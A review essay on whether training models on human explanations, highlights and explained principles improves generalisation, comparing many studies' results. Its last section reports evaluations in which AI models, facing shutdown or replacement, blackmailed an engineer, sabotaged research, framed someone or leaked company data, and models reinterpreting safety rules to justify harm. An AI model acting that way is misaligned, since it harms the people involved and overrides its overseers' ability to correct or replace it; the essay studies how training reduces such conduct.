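*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) uses written explanations to help a model identify relations in text, such as whether two people are married. One of the 40 explanations for the marriage task is that the two people went on a honeymoon. BERT processes each sentence with each explanation, as if they were the premise and hypothesis of an inference pair, and a classifier uses the results to choose the relation. The explanations are therefore part of the model's input at test time as well as in training. BERT stays frozen, so only the classifier learns from the new labels.

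The explanations raised F1 from 52.9 to 63.5 on the marriage task, and from 49.7 to 52.4 on a task about whether a chemical causes a disease. When Murty and colleagues replaced the words in the explanations with random ones, F1 on the marriage task rose only to 56.4, about a third of the original gain, and F1 on the chemical task did not improve (49.6).

Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, repeated the experiment with an increasing share of random words in the explanations. On the marriage task with BERT frozen, they also found that fully random explanations did worse than real ones but better than none. On the disease task, random words did no harm, which contradicts the earlier result.

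They then trained all of BERT's parameters, which is the more common practice. Real explanations gave almost no benefit in this setting, and random words again did about as well. The table gives average F1 over five runs. TACRED is a larger dataset with 41 relations.

| Training, all parameters adjustable | Marriage | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75.5 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| Written explanations | 76.0 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
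| Four trainable tokens with no meaning | 76.7 | 57.3 | 67.6 |

Cui and Chen argue that explanations help by giving the model extra context that training can adapt, whatever the explanations say. This is a third account, in which explanations give the model more room to learn instead of restraining it. The trainable tokens in the table start out random but learn from the labels, so once trained they are no longer a meaningless control. When both BERT and the random tokens were frozen, training failed to converge on the marriage task, and F1 on the disease task was 45.4, below the score without explanations.

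Both studies tested models on held-out examples from the datasets used for training, so they provide evidence about why explanations help on familiar data, but not about whether explanations stop models from relying on shortcuts that fail on other data.

### Random words with a larger language model

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained it to rate how natural, complete and on-topic conversations were. Language models wrote both the ratings and the explanations in the training data, so this isn't direct evidence about human explanations.

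Real explanations usually made ratings more accurate, even on conversations from another source. Each model was trained on one of six datasets and tested on the other five. For naturalness, adding explanations lowered the error in 27 of the 30 combinations. For example, the mean squared error of a model trained on film dialogue fell from 0.0385 to 0.0162 on questions about Amazon products.

They then replaced the explanations with five kinds of random text. One used words from an ordinary dictionary. The other four took words from the real explanations, either from all of them or only from those with the same rating, and with or without regard to word frequency. Real explanations gave the best results. All four kinds of random text made from their words also beat training on labels alone, while dictionary words did about the same as labels alone, or slightly worse, on several datasets.

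Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as a regulariser. Their label-only models often began to overfit after one pass through the training data, getting worse on test conversations, while models with real explanations remained stable. But most of the random texts carried useful information. Words taken from explanations of low ratings might include "robotic" and "repetitive", which indicate what makes a conversation unnatural even when the words are jumbled. The dictionary words had no such link to the task and helped least. Useful content could therefore account for the pattern at least as well as regularisation.

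Experiments with prompts support the same conclusion. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that swapping explanations between examples from the same domain had mixed effects, while using explanations from another domain consistently lowered performance.

Shah and colleagues trained their random-text models on a mixture of all six datasets, and six of the seven test sets came from those same sources. The seventh contained 500 expert-rated conversations. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from one dataset to another would remain if random words replaced the explanations.

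### Why familiar test data can give the wrong answer

An experiment with mathematics problems suggests that the choice of test data matters a great deal. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models to write out a calculation and then the answer. A program produced both the problems and the calculations. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the unfamiliar ones needed 20 to 23. A model that always answers zero would be right about 15% of the time.

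| Training | Familiar problems | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculations | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of each calculation scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Calculations from other problems | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Answers only | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The value of the explanations' content was much clearer on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Models trained on wrong calculations solved 82% of familiar problems, while models trained on answers alone solved 88%, so the wrong calculations did harm. On longer, unfamiliar problems, both did little better than always answering zero, while models trained on correct calculations still solved most of them.

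The second row shows that text can be useful without being readable. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words and symbols at the start of each calculation, and accuracy hardly changed, even though the models then never wrote a valid calculation. But scrambling the first 30% of the sentences sharply reduced performance on long problems.

A calculation completes some of the steps needed to reach the answer, whereas a reason for a film review's label may only comment on the label. So we can't assume that the content of human explanations matters as much as it did here. But a control that performs as well as real explanations on familiar data could still fail on new data.

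### How much of the gain survives without the content

The table compares the main controls, using the share r defined above. For VisFIS, it measures the gain over training on labels only.

| Study | Replacement for the real explanations | Unfamiliar test data? | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | Irrelevant or random regions | Yes, answer frequencies changed | About 1 |
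| Ying and colleagues, three datasets | Random regions | Yes, answer frequencies changed | −0.5 to −0.6 |
| Stacey and colleagues, MNLI | Attention targets shuffled within each sentence | Yes, other genres of text | Below 0 |
| Murty and colleagues, marriage | Random words | No | 0.3 |
| Murty and colleagues, disease | Random words | No | About 0 |
| Cui and Chen, all parameters adjustable | Random words | No | No reliable gain to divide |
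| Shah and colleagues | Five kinds of random text | Mostly no | Partial, and least with dictionary words |

The study by Shrestha and colleagues is the only one in which training with meaningless explanations clearly produced the whole gain on unfamiliar data. Its result seems solid for HINT and SCR on that dataset, but it shouldn't be generalised to every method or kind of shift. VisFIS, with the same base model and a similar shift, benefited from the content of the marks. So whether the content of an explanation matters depends on how training uses it as well as on the task.

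The inference results also limit how far we can generalise from film reviews. Stacey and colleagues guided top-layer attention towards the marked words. A model can meet that target without relying more on those words, but shuffling the targets still pushed accuracy below the baseline. Ross and colleagues also considered whether the gains from written reasons come from regularisation, and found that BART-large was less robust with shuffled reasons than with real ones.

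These controls are good evidence that wrong explanations can do harm, but they don't prove that correct ones help by removing a shortcut. A fairer comparison would also give the label-only model a regulariser, as Ying and colleagues did by hiding random regions. If that closes the gap, there is no need to pay annotators for explanations. Shrestha and colleagues matched HINT and SCR by pushing the answers towards zero on 1% of the training examples, without anyone marking images.

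## How much does it matter who wrote the explanation, and how well?

The experiments with shuffled and random explanations showed that wrong explanations can make a model worse. Human explanations are often incomplete or careless, so some of the weak results may come from poor explanations rather than from the method of training on them.

### Do the marked words support the answer?

A measure called sufficiency compares a model's confidence when it reads the whole text with its confidence when it reads only the marked words. Let M(x)_y be the probability that the model gives the correct label y for the full text x, and let r be the text without its unmarked words. Then:

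$$\text{suff}(x) = M(x)_y - M(r)_y$$

In an invented example, a classifier gives "a dull horror film" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and gives "dull" alone 0.75. The sufficiency is 0.15, so the unmarked words added a little. Another review reads "I expected a mess, but the cast is superb", and the annotator marked only "superb". If the probability of "positive" is 0.70 for the full review and 0.95 for the marked word, the sufficiency is −0.25, because the unmarked words were misleading the model. A value near zero means that the highlight supports the answer about as well as the full text does. (Confusingly, a high value means that the highlight is less sufficient.)

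How well a model predicts from highlighted words alone depends on the model as well as the highlight. A model trained on complete sentences may fail on a few disconnected words even when they contain all the evidence. Training it on highlights as well solves this problem, but the model can then infer the label from which words people chose to mark. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that after such training BERT got almost every e-SNLI example right from highlights alone. They think this is probably because the annotators had different highlighting instructions for each label.

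### Highlights that leave out evidence

Carton and colleagues studied why highlights rarely improve accuracy. They used e-SNLI and two datasets of longer texts: MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is right, and FEVER, where it checks claims against Wikipedia. When BERT, trained on full texts, read only the human highlights, its accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68% to 74%, so these highlights clearly contain useful information.

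They then deliberately damaged the MultiRC highlights. BERT did better with highlights than with the full text until about 40% of the marked words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm, so it seems better to mark too much than too little. On the other two datasets, highlights stopped being useful when just 10% of the marked words were missing.

BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of the MultiRC highlights when it read only the marked text. It would have got 27% of these cases right from the full text, so the highlights turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all cases. BERT got the rest wrong from the full text too, and many of those questions were probably just hard for it, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the annotators' work was poor.

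Carton and colleagues used these findings to change a system in which one part selects words and another answers from them. They penalised the system more for missing a marked word than for selecting an unmarked one, and had it select whole sentences. They also let the answering part read the full text, with the selected words tagged. Finally, they tried ignoring every highlight from which the model couldn't get the right answer. The table shows accuracy for ordinary BERT, the basic system trained on highlights, and the best version with and without this last change.

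| Dataset | BERT, labels only | Basic system | Best version, all highlights | Best version, selected highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.8 |

Selecting the better highlights did not improve accuracy and lowered it on two datasets, perhaps because it left fewer highlights to learn from. The gain of 3.1 points on MultiRC came from the other changes, and may be partly luck, since it comes from the best of 72 trained versions. All the tests used familiar data, so they show how a model can make better use of imperfect highlights but not whether this helps when the data changes.

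### Which highlights help on new topics?

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency predicts which highlights will help. They trained BERT, ModernBERT (a more recent model of the same type), Pythia and GPT-Neo, with three seeds each. Pythia and GPT-Neo are autoregressive, meaning that each word can draw only on earlier ones. The six datasets covered argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, inference and two grammatical tasks, which the team divided into 14 versions. Training matched each model's top-layer attention to the highlights.

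Only argument detection included a test on unfamiliar topics. In this task, the model decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage, and it can be tested on the topics it trained on or on new ones. The table gives the F1 score of each model trained only on labels and the factor by which highlights multiplied that score.

| Model | Same topics: labels only | Same topics: effect of highlights | New topics: labels only | New topics: effect of highlights |
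|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.8 | × 1.01 | 69.2 | × 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | 73.3 | × 1.01 | 70.2 | × 0.97 |
| Pythia | 74.1 | × 0.93 | 71.2 | × 0.93 |
| GPT-Neo | 67.7 | × 0.99 | 67.4 | × 0.97 |

Highlights raised BERT's score on new topics to about 79 and reduced the gap between familiar and new topics from 12 points to about 3. This is what we'd expect if highlights stopped BERT from relying on words specific to the training topics. The other three models did slightly worse on new topics with highlights than without them.

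BERT was also the only model with a large gap to close. Without highlights, it had the best score on familiar topics but fell behind ModernBERT and Pythia on new ones. It may have relied more on topic words than they did, and so had more to gain. But with only three seeds, one or two poor label-only runs could also explain some of the difference, as seems to have happened with film reviews. Kamp and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.18 for the gain, but they calculated it by resampling the same three runs, so it can't account for variation those runs missed.

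The highlights in this dataset are also unusually close to the label. They mark the text that annotators had identified as arguments, and the task is to say whether a sentence contains an argument. Highlights in a film review are less closely tied to the label, because readers can disagree about which phrases determined it.

Across all 14 versions and four models, highlights raised the average score in 27 of 56 comparisons, and the interval excluded a loss in only 10 of those 27. The datasets whose highlights were most sufficient did not reliably gain more. The correlation for BERT was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six datasets it could easily be chance. It was weak or absent for the other models.

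For individual examples, the relation even seemed to be reversed, with models doing better on the examples with the least sufficient highlights. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mostly captures how the unmarked words affect the prediction. Part of the reversal follows from arithmetic. If sufficiency is above 0.5, the full-text probability of the correct label must also be above 0.5, so a model choosing between two labels is certain to be right, and if sufficiency is below −0.5, it is certain to be wrong. Sufficiency therefore partly measures whether the model already gets an example right, so it is a poor way to judge the highlight.

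### When annotators disagree

A highlight also depends on who made it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and highlights from 744 people in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). One person from each group labelled each text and marked the words that supported their choice.

All six people chose the same label for 44% of the customer reviews, 58% of the film review sentences and 32% of the common-sense questions. Even on these texts, they marked different words. On the two sentiment tasks, young Black annotators' highlights matched the other groups' highlights least well, while white annotators' highlights tended to match best.

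Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 models on labels alone and compared the models' attributions with each group's highlights. On sentiment, the models usually matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, though young white annotators were an exception on film reviews. On the common-sense questions, the models matched all groups about equally well. Larger models generally matched people's highlights less well, although they predicted labels slightly better.

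These differences were fairly small. The average match between a model and the annotators was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Each text had only one annotator per group, so there is no way to tell how much two people from the same group would have differed. Some of the apparent group differences may therefore be differences between individuals.

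Jakobsen and colleagues infer that models will probably be less robust for groups whose marks they match less well, but they did not test this. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt it, because a closer match to human marks often did not predict accuracy on new data.

The risk is clearer when a model trains on the highlights, because penalising it for relying on unmarked words can teach it to ignore useful words that the annotators missed. Suppose a review site's annotators are mostly over 50 and don't recognise "sick" as praise, so they leave it unmarked in "the soundtrack is sick, great film". The penalty then trains the model to ignore "sick". This does little harm while most users are also over 50, because their positive reviews usually contain "great" or something similar. If younger users join and write only "the soundtrack is sick", the model ignores the one word that shows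 the review is positive. A model trained only on labels might have learned from the same reviews that "sick" can be praise.

If the new users would also choose different labels, there is a concept shift, and highlights from the old annotators can't fix that. The low rates of full agreement suggest this could happen often, at least in tasks that depend on personal judgement.

One response is to recruit annotators from several groups and merge their marks. Using hate speech posts that several people had each highlighted, Kamp and colleagues compared marking every word that anyone chose with marking only the words that everyone chose. They conclude that the first method works better, because its scores were usually a higher multiple of the baseline. But the final scores, calculated from their published ratios, don't support this.

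| Model | Anyone's marks: labels only | Anyone's marks: effect | Anyone's marks: final score | Everyone's marks: labels only | Everyone's marks: effect | Everyone's marks: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.0 | × 1.01 | 66.7 | 67.3 | × 0.99 | 66.6 |
| Pythia | 58.2 | × 1.07 | 62.3 | 62.1 | × 1.03 | 64.0 |
| ModernBERT | 49.9 | × 1.22 | 60.9 | 54.7 | × 1.14 | 62.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 54.2 | × 1.02 | 55.3 | 54.1 | × 1.02 | 55.2 |

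The label-only models saw no highlights, so their scores should be the same in both versions apart from chance. For three of the four models, these scores were lower in the merged version, which makes the gains from highlights look larger there. With highlights, Pythia and ModernBERT scored higher when trained on the words everyone had marked. Merging is still sensible if missing evidence does more harm than extra words, as on MultiRC, but this experiment adds little support for it and used only familiar data.

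### Human and model-written text

Written reasons and worked solutions raise another problem, because a language model has to learn to produce them word by word. Several studies have found that models learn more from solutions written by other models than from those written by people, even when the human solutions are correct.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) made one of the early comparisons in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B on 1,000 examples at a time, using either the human-written text in each dataset or text GPT-4 wrote for the same questions. The table shows accuracy on the dataset used for training and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before this training, Mistral scored 41.3% on GSM8K and Llama 35.0%.

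| Model and training text | Same dataset: human | Same dataset: GPT-4 | GSM8K: human | GSM8K: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, algebra solutions | 20.6 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 55.3 |
| Mistral, common-sense reasons | 68.0 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama, algebra solutions | 12.6 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama, common-sense reasons | 63.1 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 37.9 |

GPT-4's text gave better results than human text on familiar data in all four cases. On GSM8K, human text sharply lowered the score in three cases, while GPT-4's text never lowered it. The common-sense reasons most closely resemble the written reasons in e-SNLI, and training Llama on the human-written common-sense reasons cut its maths score by more than half.

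Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, which they measure with perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gives token w_i the probability p after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity is:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower probabilities raise it. Human solutions had higher perplexity than model-written ones. To separate familiarity from content, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions and sorted the versions by perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more familiar versions and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones.

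Human solutions can also be more useful when they are rewritten in a style familiar to the model. Mistral reached 51.0% accuracy on GSM8K after training on human GSM8K solutions that it had rewritten in its own style, compared with 43.4% after training on the originals. The rewritten set covered only 74% of the training examples, because the team discarded rewrites with wrong answers.

### Keeping other abilities

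The losses on GSM8K suggest that unfamiliar text can damage skills a model already has. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on Python programming or competition maths, then tested them on that task and on others, including science questions and database queries. The training text was either the dataset's solutions or correct solutions the model had written itself. In a third version, they kept the dataset's solutions but excluded the most surprising tokens, between a fifth and a quarter of the total, from the training loss.

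The table shows the percentage change from each model's original score. The first figure is the average for the other tasks, and the second is for the task used in training.

| Model and training task | Original solutions | Model's own solutions | Original, surprising tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, programming | −38.2 / −21.8 | −8.1 / +5.7 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
| Gemma, maths | −36.7 / −22.8 | −1.7 / +9.1 | −2.9 / +7.8 |
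| Llama, programming | −34.7 / −2.2 | +3.1 / +1.6 | −0.2 / +3.2 |
| Llama, maths | −14.1 / −17.8 | +0.3 / +9.6 | −0.3 / +6.4 |

Leaving out the surprising tokens prevented nearly all of the damage, so the problem was not that people wrote the solutions. Wu and colleagues think this works because training on familiar tokens changes the model's parameters less.

Human explanations are most useful when they contain information the model hasn't already learned. New information is likely to be surprising, so a method that skips surprising tokens may protect the model's existing skills by discarding what the person had to add. Gemma's programming results are consistent with this, because it kept its other abilities but didn't get better at programming. These tests measure whether a model keeps its existing skills, not whether it can perform a newly learned task on unfamiliar data.

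### Familiar wording is not enough

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) report that training on model-written solutions can work better than training on human ones, even when every model-written solution has the wrong final answer. After training on 594 GSM8K problems, Gemma 2 2B scored 29% with human solutions, 38% with correct solutions from a larger Gemma model and 40% with that model's incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect solutions contained good reasoning followed by a small mistake.

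Content still mattered a great deal. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write completely flawed solutions to competition problems. Gemma 2 2B scored 8% with these, compared with 17% with human solutions and 23% with correct model-written ones. The flawed solutions were about as familiar to the model as the correct model-written ones.

Paraphrasing the human solutions with the larger model raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 30% to 37%, more than any other training text. It is unclear whether familiarity with the wording caused the gain, because paraphrasing lowered the average perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems too small a change to explain seven points. Each score is the highest that the model reached at any point in training, which makes small differences less reliable. All the tests were on familiar data.

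Better human writing has not closed the gap either. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked people experienced in maths competitions to write out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail. The team revised the solutions three times, adding special cases and failed attempts introduced by phrases such as "But wait...". They trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 problems from recent competitions.

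Training on the four human versions gave accuracies of 3.9% to 5.5%, and the revisions did not improve the results. Training on solutions to the same 50 problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, gave 19.3%. When an ordinary language model edited the last human version, accuracy rose to between 7.8% and 10.0%. But thousands of solutions written by that ordinary model gave only 11% to 12%, so model authorship alone does not make text good training material. Du and colleagues suspect that the reasoning model's solutions are useful because they show the search for an answer, whereas people usually reconstruct their reasoning after finding the answer.

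### Reasons for labels on unfamiliar data

Model-written reasons for labels may not have the same advantage as model-written solutions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, compared human and model-written reasons for inference labels and included an out-of-distribution test. They gave Llama 3 70B four people's labels for each of 341 sentence pairs, with reasons written either by those people or by Llama, and had it estimate how a large group would divide between the three labels. They then trained the final classifier, RoBERTa, on these estimates rather than on the reasons themselves.

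The table shows F1 on the three parts of ANLI, the difficult dataset on which matching attention to highlights had failed to help.

| What RoBERTa learned from | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four people's labels, no reasons | 0.402 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Estimates based on labels and human reasons | 0.400 | 0.330 | 0.344 |
| Estimates based on labels and model-written reasons | 0.411 | 0.324 | 0.319 |

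Reasons written by humans and by models gave similar results, and neither clearly improved on the four labels alone. Most scores were close to the one third expected from guessing, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference in quality.

He and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reasons helped more consistently than human ones on misleading inputs, but their experiment used prompting and involved no training. There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model on the same labels with human reasons, model-written reasons or no reasons, and then compares the results on a new dataset for the same task. Such a study should also include human reasons rewritten in a model's style, to separate the effect of what people know from the effect of how they write.

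## Does teaching a language model why conduct is right improve how it acts in new situations?

Many language models now work as agents, sending emails, running programs and taking other actions with little supervision. To guide them, some developers write principles of conduct with reasons and train the models on both. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. The case for giving reasons is the same as for highlights. Several motives can fit the same examples of good behaviour, and an explanation can indicate which one to learn.

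These experiments differ from those on classification in both the test and the training text. Researchers put a model in a situation unlike its training examples and count how often it does something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing a colleague. People write the principles and many of the reasons, but language models expand them into millions of words of conversations, articles and stories, so the reasons reach the trained model mostly in another model's words.

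### Advice on other people's dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. When a model working as an agent in a fictional test learned that engineers planned to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed one of them to prevent this. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so the models had little preparation for such a situation.

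The team ran three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged the rates of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios, keeping only responses in which the model had resisted the temptation, and the rate fell to 15%.

Next, they generated new responses to such scenarios with an added instruction, such as to act transparently and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without being told. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

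The third dataset was much less like the test. It consisted of chats in which the user, not the model, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to disrupt the network without human approval. The existing limit dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit, because it doesn't know the grid and because the people responsible for operating it should take part in the decision. It recommends finding out what went wrong in the earlier incident before giving the software more authority.

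| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the test, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios close to the test, more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data in a larger amount (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |

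The advice worked as well as 28 times as much data close to the test. It also gave the best result of these experimental models on a broader automated assessment of conduct, which matters more, because training on near copies of a test can fix the test result without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic seems to have had this experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios close to the test, that model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. (The two models differ in other ways as well, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

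### Better reasons or better responses?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their results fit this conclusion, but their comparisons change several things at once.

The first set of responses already contained some reasons. In one, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity", so the comparison is between less and more ethical reasoning. The extra instructions also covered how to behave, such as speaking up about unjust rules while still obeying them, so the second set may have shown better conduct as well as better reasoning.

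We also can't tell why the final rewrite helped. After Claude had drafted its advice with part of the constitution in view, a new instance of Claude rewrote the response to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training, so advice on ethical dilemmas evidently isn't enough by itself. But a rewrite can improve the recommendation, the reasons for it and the tone, and any of these could have produced the benefit.

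A cleaner experiment would delete the reasons from the finished responses but keep the recommendations, then train one model on the original responses and another on the edited ones. Another would swap the reasons between responses, as researchers have done with written reasons for labels. The study ran neither experiment. It does show that the amount of data doesn't explain the differences between the sets close to the test, since the results were similar when the team cut the sets to 8,000 responses each.

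Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, podcast transcripts and other ordinary text. Some were stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and learns from the scores a grader gives them.

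### The cheese experiment

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the model usually gets the reasons and the examples of good conduct together. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They taught the reasons during midtraining, the stage after general pretraining and before the model learns to hold conversations. They then taught the behaviour with examples.

Their simplest experiment concerned cheese and had four steps:

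1. They wrote two specifications with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a concern for affordable, accessible goods, and the other by a liking for American things.
2. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on documents discussing one specification each.
3. They trained both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expresses the cheese preferences. The chats fit either motive.
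4. They tested the first copy on choices in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second on political opinions.

The first model tended to prefer cheaper items, and the second tended to take more pro-American positions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these preferences more weakly. The results are averages over four seeds.

For this to show that reasons change what a model learns from examples, it isn't enough for the documents to have an effect. Text that praises affordability might make a model prefer cheap things whatever it learns about cheese. The documents should have a larger effect when the chats follow than when they don't. If T is a model's score for the trait, the difference is:

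$$I = \big[T_{\text{documents, chats}} - T_{\text{chats}}\big] - \big[T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big]$$

In an invented example, the documents raise the score from 0.30 to 0.50 without the chats and from 0.35 to 0.65 with them. The documents add 0.20 without the chats and 0.30 with them, so I is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated this for six models and both motives. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. Mistral-Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.20) but almost none for America, while Llama had the largest effect for America (0.16) and none for affordability. The researchers ran each setting once and had to reconstruct part of the original method, so some of the inconsistency could be noise. Still, testing only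 one of these models could easily have given the wrong impression.

### Misconduct in a simulated company

Li and colleagues also tested their method on conduct. In the test, a model that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Their specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers midtrained the models on documents about this specification, then trained them on short conversations that showed good conduct but involved no such emails or tools.

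Li and colleagues derived the baseline from deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason through a written specification before it answers. They trained it on conversations that included this reasoning, but without the midtraining. The table gives the misconduct rates they reported for two open models, followed by the rates Baines and colleagues measured when they retested the same trained models.

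| Model | Untreated | Baseline | With midtraining | Untreated, retested | Baseline, retested | With midtraining, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% | 51% | 14% | 11% |

Midtraining had a large effect on Qwen2.5, and the effect held when Baines and colleagues repeated the training. They found misconduct rates of 6% with midtraining and 44% without. For Qwen3, the baseline had already removed most of the misconduct, and midtraining reduced it by only another 3 percentage points in the retest.

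The comparison is also somewhat unfair to deliberative alignment. The full method includes reinforcement learning, which the baseline lacked, and the midtrained models had seen a large amount of extra text about the specification. So the experiment shows that the documents add something to this kind of fine-tuning, but it does not show that midtraining is better than deliberative alignment.

More example conversations could partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct as without them. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the conversations included reasoning, but with the largest datasets its misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents. This looks like the pattern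 with highlights and written reasons, where explanations mainly reduced the need for labelled data. The near-zero rates may also mean that the test had become too easy to reveal a difference. Each data point comes from one training run.

### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

The documents might help because they explain the rules, or only because they describe them at greater length. To find out, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead split each rule into many detailed ones to match the second's length. They trained models on the same amount of text for each specification.

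Adding reasons and adding detailed rules both reduced misconduct, so at least part of the benefit of explained rules could come from specifying good conduct more fully. Reasons had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. With rules alone, this happened 20% of the time in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Qwen3. Detailed rules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons lowered them to 2% and 0%. Because the specifications with reasons were as long as those with detailed rules, this is better evidence for reasons than the comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*. But it concerns how the models argued, and a model can do harm without misreading a rule.

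Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such advantage. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each on a different constitution containing the same five rules. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules, the second said only that the constitution assigned them to the model, and the third based them on a value. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking some of the rules. The three models behaved much alike before and after this training. The model with value-based rules was also about as likely as the others to argue that its rule against harm did not apply, whereas reasons had largely prevented such arguments in the experiment with Qwen.

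The model did learn the reasons, because it cited the value when asked to justify its choices. But the reasons were odd. The value was loyalty to America, and the constitution's reason for not helping to cause serious harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A reason about the people who might be harmed could work better. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model, once per constitution, and their reinforcement learning directly opposed the rules, which is a harsher test than an unfamiliar situation. Their result is good evidence that not every explanation helps, but weaker evidence against relevant explanations.

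### Conflicting examples and undemonstrated rules

Baines and colleagues tested how much midtraining can achieve when the examples are imperfect. In their fictional world, an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria such as how long they have waited for work. Another describes clerks who maximise profit. All the models then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favour the same crew.

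When the two motives later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model (GLM-4.5-Air) trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The same model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The examples were identical, so the documents determined which motive each model learned from them. The cheese experiment showed the same effect, but it was much weaker.

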